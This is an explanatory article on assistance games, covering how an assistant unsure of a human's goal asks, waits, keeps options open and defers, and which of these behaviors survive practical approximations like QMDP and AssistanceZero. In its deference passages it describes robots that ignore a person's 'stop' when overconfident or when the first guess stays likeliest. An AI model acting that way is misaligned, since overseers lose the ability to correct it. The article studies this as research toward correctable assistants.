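# Which Helping Behaviors Survive Practical Approximations of Goal Uncertainty

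## What an assistant that reasons exactly about an unknown goal would do

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which an assistant (a robot, in most of the papers) helps a human without knowing at the start what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows which outcomes produce it, so the assistant has to infer this from what the human says and does. AI researchers use the model to study how a machine could help people who have not written down completely and correctly what they want from it.

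An assistant that solves such a game exactly behaves much like a good human helper. It asks a question only when the answer would change its plans. It starts on work that will be useful whatever the answer is, and it stops when the human objects. Nobody has to program in these behaviors, because they follow from maximizing expected reward while the goal is uncertain. But problems much larger than toy examples can't be solved exactly, so working systems use planning shortcuts, groups of learned reward predictors, thresholds on uncertainty, or a language model's stated confidence instead. Each substitute changes the calculation that produced the good behavior, so the behavior may not survive.

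### The game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; the journal version of a 2007 conference paper) describes an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal and chooses actions to help. In its "doorman" test world, a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the assistant tries to open the right doors ahead of them. The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The assistant can see everything except the person's goal.

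Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a two-player game. The goal is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and the hidden goal. The game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function from someone's behavior. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will end up trying to get coffee for itself, whereas the robot in the game tries to get coffee for the person.

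Fern and colleagues model the human as part of the environment, acting as if the assistant were not there, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as a second player who may have reason to teach the robot. In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, so two staples are worth 0.02 more than one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

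This kind of teaching is efficient but fragile. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) found in a related setting that purely communicative strategies can reach optimal learning performance, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the message differently from how the human encoded it.

Fixing a model of the human makes the assistant's problem much simpler. Once a rule specifies how a person with a given goal would act in a given state, the assistant can treat the person as part of the environment rather than as a second player. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here only the goal is hidden, and it does not change during the episode. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*,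 describe this as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of these MDPs but cannot observe which.

### A pie for Alice

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) illustrates an assistant that reasons exactly with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three.

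Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry. The right pie is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0. Asking Alice subtracts 1 point because it bothers her. She comes home at about the time the crust is ready, and if the robot has done nothing by then, dinner is late, which subtracts 2 points.

The robot's probabilities over goals are its belief. Write b(g) for the probability of goal g, and π(a | s, g) for the chance that a person with goal g would take action a in state s. When the robot sees the human do a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

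b′(g) = b(g) · π(a | s, g) / Z

where Z is the sum of the top line over all goals, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer to a question enters the formula in the same way as any other action. Suppose that before leaving, Alice took a bag of blueberries out of the freezer, and that she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted blueberry pie and 0.1 if she wanted either of the others. The three products are 0.05 for apple, 0.24 for blueberry and 0.02 for cherry. Dividing by their sum, 0.31, puts the belief in blueberry at 0.77, up from 0.3, without a word from anyone.

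The accuracy of this update depends on the assumption about how people act on their goals. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually do what serves the goal and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a simulated robot took its human teacher to be in a grid navigation task. The robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately rational. It learned nothing if it took the human's behavior for random. If it expected perfection, many different goals predicted the same path, so the robot couldn't infer from the path which of them the human had.

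Next, the worth of a question. Let V(b) be the expected reward of the best action under belief b, with no more learning to come:

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(g) · R(a, g)

with the sum running over goals. The value of information of a question q is the average of V after the answer minus V now:

VOI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b after y) − V(b)

with the sum running over possible answers y. For the original pie, V(b) is 5, since the best guess is apple and apple is right half the time. After an answer it is 10. The information is worth 5 and costs 1, so the robot should ask.

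A narrower question is worth less. Half the time, the answer to "Is it apple?" is yes, and the robot is certain which pie is wanted. If the answer is no, blueberry has probability 0.6 and cherry 0.4. The expected reward therefore rises only from 5 to 8, so the question is worth 3. "What color should the house be?" is worth nothing because the answer doesn't change the probability of any pie.

The formula depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. Suppose Alice is easygoing and a wrong pie is worth 9.5 to her, while the robot is as unsure as before. Guessing now yields 9.75 and an answer would add only 0.25. Asking subtracts 1, so the robot should guess. The entropy of its belief, which measures how spread out the belief is, is about 1.49 bits in both cases, so a robot that looked only at entropy could not tell them apart.

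The exact solution applies this reasoning across the whole task. Its value function satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(o | s, a, b) · V(s′, b′) ]

Here R(s, a, b) is the immediate reward averaged over the belief, o is the assistant's next observation, s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and γ is the discount factor on later rewards (1 in the kitchen). Everything that follows depends on the b′ on the right-hand side, which makes the assistant consider what it will know after an action when deciding whether to take it.

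In the kitchen, an assistant that reasons exactly would make the crust first and ask Alice when she walks in, which yields 9. Guessing yields 5. Waiting for Alice, asking and then doing all the work yields 10 − 1 − 2 = 7.

### Learning first and acting later, or one plan for both

Shah and colleagues compare the exact assistant with a more familiar design, which they call reward learning. A reward learner has one module that works out what the person wants and another that acts on that conclusion, which may be a whole distribution over reward functions. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah attributed the advantage of assistance to merging these two functions. The assistant can then plan to learn more later. For example, it can plan to make the crust, wait, ask which filling the person wants, and then add it. The two-module design cannot make such a plan, because one module handles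 the asking while the other handles the baking.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance. Shah and colleagues proved the two equivalent when the game has a first phase for communication and a second for action. An exact assistant can therefore always act like a reward learner, so its expected score is never lower if both have the same belief and the same model of the human. In Alice's kitchen, the difference is 2 points, the penalty for the late dinner.

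Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that in the second phase, when the robot will learn nothing more, it should act as if the average of its possible reward functions were the true one. In the office-supplies example, a robot that believes a paperclip is worth anywhere between 0 and 1/3 should act as if it were worth 1/6. The robot therefore has a reason to ask or wait only if it expects to learn more.

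Alternating the two modules, so that the robot learns a little, acts a little and learns again, closes the gap when the only crust is plain. Every pie starts with that crust, so even a robot that has settled on apple makes it and can still ask about the filling in time. Alternating fails when the robot can also make a cinnamon crust, which makes an apple pie worth 11 and spoils the other two. A module that treats its current belief as final compares 5.5 for cinnamon and apple with 5 for plain and apple, so it chooses cinnamon. When Alice comes home, her answer is useless half the time because the crust has already spoiled the pie she wants. The exact robot compares 5.5 with 9, the value of making the plain crust and asking her about the filling, so it makes the plain crust.

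The second advantage is that the assistant can tell which questions are relevant. Shah described a household robot that sensibly asks when Alice likes to eat, then what color she would paint the house, and then where she would like to hide if aliens landed from Mars. All of these bear on her reward function, but to see that the last one can wait, the robot has to know what situations it is likely to face, and that knowledge is in the planning module. This advantage is less exclusive than the first. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a reward learner that chooses its queries to find a good policy, whereas earlier methods tried to learn the reward function equally well everywhere. It clearly outperformed those methods in simulated driving and robot-control tasks. A reward learner can thus pick relevant questions if its designers let it look at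 the policies it might end up with. However, it still gathers answers in order to train a policy, and asking a question later is not one of the actions available to that policy.

The third advantage is that an assistant can learn from what people do anyway. In Shah's example, a robot loading the dishwasher sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake from start to finish and help the next time, but the assistant helps while she is still baking, which matters most when a task comes up only once.

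Shah acknowledged the argument's limits. The paper sets out the mathematics and examines whether people would want the optimal agent. It does not cover how to get such an agent, or anything near it.

### Six behaviors and three verdicts

Four of the exact robot's six behaviors in the kitchen are relevant asking, postponed asking, keeping options open, and learning from behavior. Relevant asking means asking only questions whose answers could change what the assistant does. Postponed asking means working first on what all the likely goals share, and asking when the answer is needed. Waiting helps even when Alice can be reached by phone all afternoon. If there is a 30 percent chance that she will mention the pie unprompted before the crust is done, waiting reduces the expected number of questions from 1 to 0.7. Keeping options open means choosing actions that leave every likely goal within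 reach, as with the plain crust. Learning from behavior means inferring the goal from what Alice does, as with the bag of blueberries.

Caution means avoiding actions whose value is uncertain and might be very bad. Suppose there is an old jar of sourdough starter on the counter. Throwing it out earns a reward of 1 for tidiness if Alice does not care about it, and −50 if she has been feeding it for years. If there is a 5 percent chance that she has, the expected reward is −1.55, so the robot leaves the jar alone. It does not ask her either, because the answer would be worth 0.95 and asking carries a penalty of 1. The exact solution weighs bad outcomes only by their probability and size. If the chance were 1 percent, the expected reward would be +0.49, and the robot would throw the jar out. Making the robot more cautious requires changing the reward function or the prior.

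Deference here means letting the human correct or stop the assistant, not postponing a question. Suppose the robot is reaching for the apples when Alice comes in early and says "stop". If she would say this with probability 0.05 when she wants apple and 0.9 when she does not, the robot's belief that she wants apple drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, and stopping to ask is clearly better. The off-switch game, a small assistance game about whether a robot lets a person turn it off, isolates this behavior. Deference also follows from the expected-reward calculation, so it depends on how sure the robot already is. A robot that started out 99 percent sure of apple would still stop and ask, but one that was 99.9 percent sure would treat the objection as a mistake and continue.

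If an approximate system asks Alice about the filling, that proves little, because almost any trigger for asking would make it ask in that situation. A better test is to change one thing in the kitchen and check whether the system's behavior changes too.

| Behavior | Change to the kitchen | What the exact robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant asking | A wrong pie is now worth 9.5 | Stops asking, though it is as unsure as before |
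| Postponed asking | Alice answers the phone, and cherry pie needs its own crust | Moves the question to before the crust |
| Keeping options open | A cinnamon crust improves apple pie and spoils the rest | Makes the plain crust |
| Caution | A jar can go in the bin, with a 5 percent chance that this costs 50 | Leaves the jar alone |
| Learning from behavior | Alice takes out blueberries, then gives a second hint just as strong | Bakes blueberry without asking |
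| Deference | Alice says "stop" as the robot reaches for the apples | Stops, then asks |

In the fifth row, the second hint raises the belief in blueberry to about 0.96. Guessing is then worth more than 9, which is the most that asking could yield.

A behavior is kept if the system shows it for the right reason, so that it appears and disappears with these changes as it does in the exact solution. It is distorted if it appears for the wrong reason, and lost if it does not appear at all. For example, a robot that questions the easygoing Alice because its entropy is high shows a distorted form of relevant asking.

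### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The first obstacle to exact planning is the number of possible histories. If the robot and Alice each choose among ten actions every minute, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories after twenty minutes, and an exact plan must specify a response to every history that the robot's own choices leave possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can discard the history and keep only the current state and its belief about the goal. This helps when many histories lead to the same belief, but in the worst case the number of beliefs grows about as fast as the number of histories.

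The number of possible goals also grows quickly, from three with three pies to more than a billion with thirty independent yes-or-no preferences about a household. To apply Bayes' rule each time Alice acts, the assistant must calculate how likely that action would be under every possible goal. If it models Alice as roughly rational, each calculation means solving a planning problem from her point of view.

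Complexity theory suggests that better algorithms will not remove the difficulty in general. For cooperative games in which each player has private observations, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is the human's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a POMDP with only as many hidden states as the number of world states times the number of goals. But solving a POMDP is still PSPACE-complete over short horizons, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Few experts expect a fast algorithm for any of these problems.

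Fern and Tadepalli proved that a POMDP is no easier to solve when its only hidden variable never changes, even if every action has a predictable effect. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two sides take turns setting the true-or-false variables of a formula. Each clause of the formula becomes a possible goal. The human sets some variables by coin flip, the assistant sets the rest, and the assistant finds out only at the end whether the clause it was serving is true. An assistant that could guarantee its reward would therefore have solved the puzzle.

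Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological. The human in the proof reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas real people reveal their goals as they act. The theorem rules out a fast method that solves every assistance problem, but it does not show whether the problems in ordinary kitchens are hard.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different difficulty, how two players can find a code together. It studies repeated one-step games in which the human sees a goal and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. With 20 goals and 20 actions for each side, there are about 10⁵² pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The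 paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This is also a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithms may do much better in particular games.

People who have tried to build these systems report the same obstacles. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers had previously explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because the decision problems are intractable. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool and doubted that current inference methods could track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems.

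Fern and Tadepalli also found a case where a simple rule does nearly as well as exact reasoning. In this case, the assistant can only offer help, the person accepts any offer that suits the goal, and ignoring a bad offer does no harm. Autocomplete is roughly like this. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in general. Under the simple rule, the assistant never looks ahead and offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals not yet ruled out, weighted by their starting probabilities. Every rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining weight, so a goal that started with probability p can cause at most log₂(1/p) rejections, and the expected number is at most the entropy of the starting belief. For beliefs like the one about Alice's pie, that means fewer than one and a half rejected offers on average, however long the task. If the person has only one acceptable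 action at each step, the rule is optimal.

The guarantee assumes that offering help carries no penalty and that refusing it does no harm. Neither assumption holds in Alice's kitchen, where asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and cinnamon can't be removed once it is in the crust.

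## Planning as if the goal will be known at the next step

The exact solution is hard to compute because the planner needs a value for every belief b′ that could follow the next observation. The approximation that takes the least computation keeps an accurate belief about the present but leaves future learning out of the plan. The assistant solves the task once for each goal, as if everyone had known that goal from the start. Each of these problems is an ordinary MDP, which planning software handles well.

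Write Q_g(s, a) for the reward to expect if the goal is g and the assistant takes action a in state s and acts perfectly for g from then on:

Q_g(s, a) = R(s, a, g) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, g) · V_g(s′)

where V_g(s′) is the best value reachable from s′ when the goal is known to be g. Three shortcuts start from these values and differ only in what they do with the belief.

QMDP averages over the goals. It picks the action a that maximizes

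Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

Thompson sampling draws a single goal g at random, with probability b(g), and picks the action that maximizes Q_g(s, a) for that goal.

Likeliest-goal planning takes the goal ĝ with the largest b(g) and picks the action that maximizes Q_ĝ(s, a).

Researchers usually trace QMDP to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). All three methods can update the belief by Bayes' rule after each human action, but they don't account for this future learning when they plan.

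### Why QMDP waits when it should ask

Suppose the crust is ready, Alice is home, and the robot still doesn't know which filling she wants. It can guess, ask her and lose 1 point, or wait and lose 0.5 points because dinner gets later.

| Action | QMDP's score | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 8.5, if the robot asks afterwards |
| Ask | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |
| Bake apple | 5 | 5 |

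QMDP gives both waiting and asking the full 10 points for the right pie, because it assumes that the robot will know the filling by the next step whatever it does now. Waiting loses fewer points than asking, so the robot waits. If Alice gives no hint, the robot's belief and the scores stay the same, so it waits again. After ten rounds there is still no pie, and the robot has lost 5 points, as many as a blind guess would have earned.

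The exact solution values the future at the average of V(s′, b′) over the possible observations, and QMDP's fault comes from replacing V(s′, b′) with Σ b′(g) · V_g(s′). The beliefs that could follow an answer always average to the belief before it. "Is it apple?" leads half the time to certainty about apple and half the time to 0.6 for blueberry and 0.4 for cherry, and the average of the two is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robot's original belief. QMDP's future term is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so averaging it over the answers gives Σ b(g) · V_g(s′) whatever the question was. If two actions have the same immediate reward and leave the kitchen in the same state, they get the same score, even if one reveals the goal and the other reveals nothing.

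According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), QMDP's value is never lower than the true value and never higher than the value computed as if the goal were already known. In Alice's kitchen, the true value is 9, QMDP's value is 9.5, and the known-goal value is 10.

QMDP can still ask questions. If waiting subtracts 1.5 instead of 0.5, waiting scores 8.5, and the robot asks Alice about the filling, just as the exact robot would. But it asks because, of the ways to put off the decision, asking subtracts the least. If it could also ask what color to paint the house, which subtracts 0.9 because Alice enjoys the subject, it would ask that instead, and it would ask again after she answered.

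The same optimism can make QMDP put off a question until it is too late. Before the crust is made, QMDP scores making it at 10 and phoning Alice at 9, so it makes the crust first. That is the right order if Alice can still be reached later. But suppose she is about to board a plane and can't be reached afterwards. The exact robot asks now and gets 9, because otherwise it would have to guess later and get 5. QMDP's scores are still 10 and 9, so its robot makes the crust first and can no longer ask her.

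The assumption is sometimes true. If the robot can put off the filling only by asking a question that fully settles the goal, it will know the goal at the next step, and QMDP compares the right numbers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends QMDP to the game with two active players and finds conditions, which it calls comparatively mild, under which the approximation is exact. Under these conditions, the human and the robot can independently work out the same unambiguous matching between goals and actions, so the human's first move reveals the goal. This requires the human to make a move that carries the information and the robot to interpret it as the human intended.

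### Betting on one goal

The other two shortcuts never ask about the pie if asking loses any points. Each plans as if one filling were certain, so asking would lose 1 point and gain nothing. Likeliest-goal planning bakes apple and earns 5 points on average. Thompson sampling bakes apple 50 percent of the time, blueberry 30 percent and cherry 20 percent. It is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so it earns 3.8 points on average.

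Thompson sampling does worse here than always guessing apple, but it comes from problems in which the same choice comes up repeatedly, such as picking among slot machines with unknown payouts. In those problems, a random choice helps the player learn what each machine pays. If Alice wanted pie every Sunday and said what she thought of each one, a few wrong pies might be worth it to learn her taste. Here she wants only one pie, so there is no later choice to improve.

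The likeliest-goal planner and the sampler also ignore what a mistake would do under the goals they have set aside. When a cinnamon crust is available, the likeliest-goal planner always makes it, because cinnamon is best for apple, and the sampler makes it half the time. QMDP compares 5.5 for cinnamon with 10 for plain and makes the plain crust, as the exact robot does. But the 10 depends on an answer from Alice that may not come. If the robot couldn't ask her, the exact robot would choose cinnamon and apple, worth 5.5, over plain and apple, worth 5. QMDP would still make the plain crust, losing half a point to keep its choice of filling open even though it would never learn which filling Alice wants.

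The approximations differ more in the sourdough jar example. At a 5 percent chance that Alice has been feeding the starter for years, the likeliest-goal planner throws it out, and the sampler does so 95 percent of the time. QMDP leaves the jar alone, but it does the same at a 1 percent chance, when the exact robot would throw it out. At 1 percent, QMDP scores throwing the jar out now at 0.49. It scores waiting one step at 0.99, because waiting has no penalty and QMDP assumes the robot will know by then whether Alice cares about the jar. QMDP makes the same assumption at every step, so the robot never throws the jar out.

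*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes a general weakness of planners built from known-state solutions: they do not take actions that are absent from all of those solutions, such as purely informative ones. This is true of sampling and likeliest-goal planning, but it is slightly too strong for QMDP, which waits even though no robot that knew the filling would. QMDP averages over goals, so it can choose a compromise that is best for no single goal. Such a compromise can be useless, as waiting is here, or it can be the most helpful thing the robot could do.

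### The door that keeps both gems reachable

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) directly compares averaging and sampling. Its system, CLIPS, infers a person's goal from their actions and instructions. It assumes the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and uses a language model to estimate how likely they would be to give their instructions under each possible plan. It then uses QMDP to choose how to help.

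The tests used two simulated worlds. In Doors, Keys & Gems, the human wants one of four gems in a grid, and the robot helps by picking up keys or unlocking doors. Each key disappears after one use. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the human is setting a table or gathering ingredients, with 6 to 12 possible goals. Instructions are often vague, such as a request for "the red key" when there are three. The researchers wrote 30 problems for the first world and 25 for the second, and a simulated human played out the rest of each task alongside the robot.

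An appendix experiment kept the same inference but replaced QMDP with sampling. The robot drew one goal from the belief and followed the best joint plan for it. In the table, precision is the share of the robot's helping actions that belonged to the best available help, and recall is the share of that help the robot gave. Plan length and the human's cost are relative to QMDP.

| World | Method | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Human's cost |
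|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys & Gems | QMDP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | Sampling | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| VirtualHome | QMDP | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VirtualHome | Sampling | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.33 |

The gap is much wider in the household. A likely reason is that household goals overlap. Someone who wants three plates on the table also needs the first two, so a robot that averages over goals has plenty to do before the exact number matters. A robot that plans for a sampled goal can be aiming for one plate too few or too many from the start.

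In one grid problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the goal to which CLIPS assigns the higher probability. Door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green one. QMDP averages over the goals and unlocks Door 3, which keeps both gems within reach. Sampling unlocks Door 2 66 percent of the time on average, which leaves the green gem out of reach even if the human wanted it. A planner that assumes the likeliest goal would unlock Door 2 every time. As with the cinnamon crust, the choice weighs a small gain for one goal against the loss of the other.

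Sampling did better in one grid problem, where the human's moves were a poor way to reach the gem they wanted and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. QMDP then gave the wrong help, whereas sampling sometimes picked the right goal by chance. The usual argument for randomizing is that it limits the damage when the belief is bad. One problem in 30 is weak evidence for this, and in the other 29 the randomness could only make the help worse.

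In the main comparison, the belief stayed fixed once the instruction had arrived. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let QMDP keep updating as the human moved, precision and recall in the grid both rose to 1.00. Updating helped far more in a version of the system that couldn't use language and relied only on the human's actions. Its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90. Watching the human can thus give the robot much of the information it would have gotten from an instruction. In VirtualHome, updating raised the average plan length to 1.12 because of one problem in which the robot and the simulated human got stuck reacting to each other.

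The robot had no way to ask questions, so these results don't cover asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant facing high uncertainty should gather information, which requires planning over future beliefs. They write that such planning would also ease the problems QMDP causes.

### Helping to steer a robot arm

Averaging has its best practical record in shared control, where a person steers a robot arm and software adds its own motion to the person's commands. For example, the person may want to spear one of several bites of food on a plate. Many earlier systems used a cautious form of likeliest-goal planning, in which they predicted the target and helped only once confidence in the prediction was high enough. Javdani (2017), in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, calls this predict-then-act and objects that on a cluttered plate the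 target often stays ambiguous until the fork has almost reached it.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) introduced the alternative of minimizing the expected cost over all the targets at once. Hindsight optimization plans for each possible outcome as if it were known in advance, then averages the results. Javdani treats it as another name for QMDP. The software continually updates its belief about the target from the person's commands and picks the motion with the lowest average remaining cost. At the start of a meal, it turns the fork the right way and brings it closer to all the bites, which is useful for every target. The calculation can run 50 times a second. POMDP solvers that could handle continuous motion took several seconds to choose an action, which would make the arm feel unresponsive.

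In the feeding study, the predict-then-act system on average took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping and helped during only 31 percent of the running time. Users said the averaging system's early help, orienting the fork and getting it near the food, was the most useful because those steps took them longest by hand. Across Javdani's user studies, people using the averaging system reached their goals faster and gave fewer commands than with systems that predicted a single goal. The studies also included a teamwork task in which a person wrapped one box while a robot stamped another. If the person's hand was heading for either the green box or the white one, the robot started on the others. In this task, people spent less time idle and collided with the robot less.

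The 2015 paper acknowledges that the method never tries to gather information, and argues that this suits the task. A person steering a robot arm constantly gives commands, which provide information without the robot having to ask, and asking the user would probably annoy them. Javdani's thesis adds that people often can't state the goal precisely, because where to put an object or how large a bite to cut can vary continuously.

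The person at the controls supplies evidence with every movement, whereas Alice is standing in the doorway waiting for her dinner.

### When short-sighted help comes close to all-knowing help

Fern and colleagues tested QMDP with twelve graduate students in two games. In the doorman game, the students needed 51 to 55 percent fewer actions than the best route without help, depending on the version. An assistant that opened doors at random would have reduced actions by 25 percent, and one that knew the goal would have reduced them by only 78 percent, since the person always has to open the first door. QMDP therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible reduction.

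The second game was set in a kitchen with eight recipes, where the person couldn't just ignore what the assistant did. Plain QMDP saved 54 percent. It tended to do nothing until one recipe had become much more likely than the rest. This was the waiting problem again, but milder, because the person kept working and so kept revealing the recipe. A second version saved 64 percent. It scored each action as if the assistant would never help again and the person would finish the dish alone, which left little reason to wait.

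Fern and colleagues also let the assistant look a few steps ahead, updating its belief along the way and using a short-sighted score only at the end. With simulated users, this raised the savings in the doorman game from 54 to 62 percent and the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. It made no significant difference in the kitchen game. Neither game let the assistant ask questions, but they expected that a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle questions.

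That is correct for Alice's pie, but the robot has to look further ahead when the penalty for waiting is smaller. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, looking one step ahead gives waiting a score of 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, which ties with asking. Looking two steps ahead gives it 8.5, so the robot asks. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot has to look ten steps ahead before asking scores higher, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

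The theoretical result about short-sighted help applies to a simpler rule than QMDP. This rule works like autocomplete, and its expected number of refused offers is at most the entropy of the starting belief. An all-knowing helper would never be refused, so if each accepted offer is worth one point, the expected number of refusals is also the rule's regret, or the reward it loses by not knowing the goal. The bound requires that the person willingly accepts good offers and that bad offers do no harm. It also requires that the person is competent without help, so that their actions are evidence about the goal, and that the assistant knows which actions a person with each goal would find acceptable.

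Each refusal at least halves the remaining weight because the rule always makes the offer that suits the largest share of it. If the offer suited goals with at least half of the weight, the refusal rules those goals out. If it suited goals with less than half, the person's chosen action suits goals with no more weight than that, and only those goals remain.

The rule does not need good starting probabilities either. If the assistant treats all goals as equally likely, the number of refused offers is at most log₂ of the number of goals. With 226 folders to choose from, that is at most seven. Fern and colleagues show that no assistant could do much better in every task by constructing a task in which even the best policy has an expected regret of half that logarithm.

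A short-sighted rule works here because offering help carries no penalty, and the assistant learns about the goal from the user's response to each offer, even though it doesn't plan to gather information. Fern and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for the general problem.

### Verdicts for the three shortcuts

Whether the robot defers to an objection depends on how its planning method uses the updated belief. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure Alice wants apples, and her saying "stop" lowers that to about 85 percent. The exact robot stops and asks, because asking scores 9 and continuing scores 8.5. QMDP also stops, because it scores waiting at 9.5, but it then waits instead of asking. The likeliest-goal planner continues with the apples, because apple is still the likeliest goal. The sampler continues about 85 percent of the time.

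| Behavior | QMDP | Sampling one goal | Likeliest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Distorted: asks only when that is the cheapest delay | Lost | Lost |
| Postponed asking | Distorted: does the shared work first, then stalls or misses the last chance to ask | Lost | Lost |
| Keeping options open | Kept, though it overpays when no answer will come | Lost | Lost |
| Caution | Distorted: also puts off risks worth taking | Lost | Lost |
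| Learning from behavior | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Deference | Kept, but waits afterwards instead of asking | Distorted: may carry on by chance | Distorted: carries on while its first guess is still the likeliest |

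## Solving the whole assistance game with learned search

Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero searches through possible continuations of the game, which lets it account for the future learning that QMDP leaves out. A neural network estimates the quantities that would take too much computation to calculate exactly, including the belief.

### A house the assistant can't see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a Minecraft-like grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell contains one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. Both the human and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Because a player can target any cell, there are over 20,000 possible actions, although most are out of reach or impossible at any given moment.

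The reward is 1 for an action that brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and −1 for an action that takes it one step further away. The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers tested the assistant only on houses that were not in its training data. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals, but this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, which is too many for any computer to apply Bayes' rule to the full list.

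Mistakes in this game can be reversed. A block in the wrong place subtracts 1, but breaking it earns the 1 back. By contrast, the cinnamon crust permanently spoils two of Alice's three pies.

### How AssistanceZero chooses an action

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular form of model-free reinforcement learning. PPO adjusts the assistant toward behavior that earned more reward, without separately inferring the goal. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. Early in training it had no information about the house, so most of its blocks were wrong, and the easiest thing to learn was to stop placing them. Its inaction might look like caution, but it came from failing to learn what the human was building rather than from any calculation of risk.

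AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the future reward
- a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

The third output is the assistant's belief. To choose a move, the assistant combines these outputs with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero can look up what each move leads to. Here the human's reply and the reward both depend on the hidden blueprint, so the search has to use predictions. One simulated continuation goes as follows:

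1. Starting from the current history, the search picks an assistant action, favoring those that have a high estimated value, that the network considers likely, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It adds both actions to the history and runs the network again, which gives a new belief. It uses the beliefs to estimate the reward for the step.
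4. It repeats this until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. There it takes the network's estimate of future reward and uses it to update the values of the actions that led there.

The assistant runs 100 of these simulations per move in training and 20 in tests, and it favors the actions the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's actual moves and the true blueprint, which the training program can access but the assistant can't. The network tended to overfit to the latest houses, so the researchers penalized changes from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 percent in a smaller test.

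### Why a search over histories can value an answer

Write h for a history and h′ for the same history with one more action by each player. The search estimates

Q(h, a) = Σ P(a_H | h) · [ r(h, a_H, a) + γ · V(h′) ]

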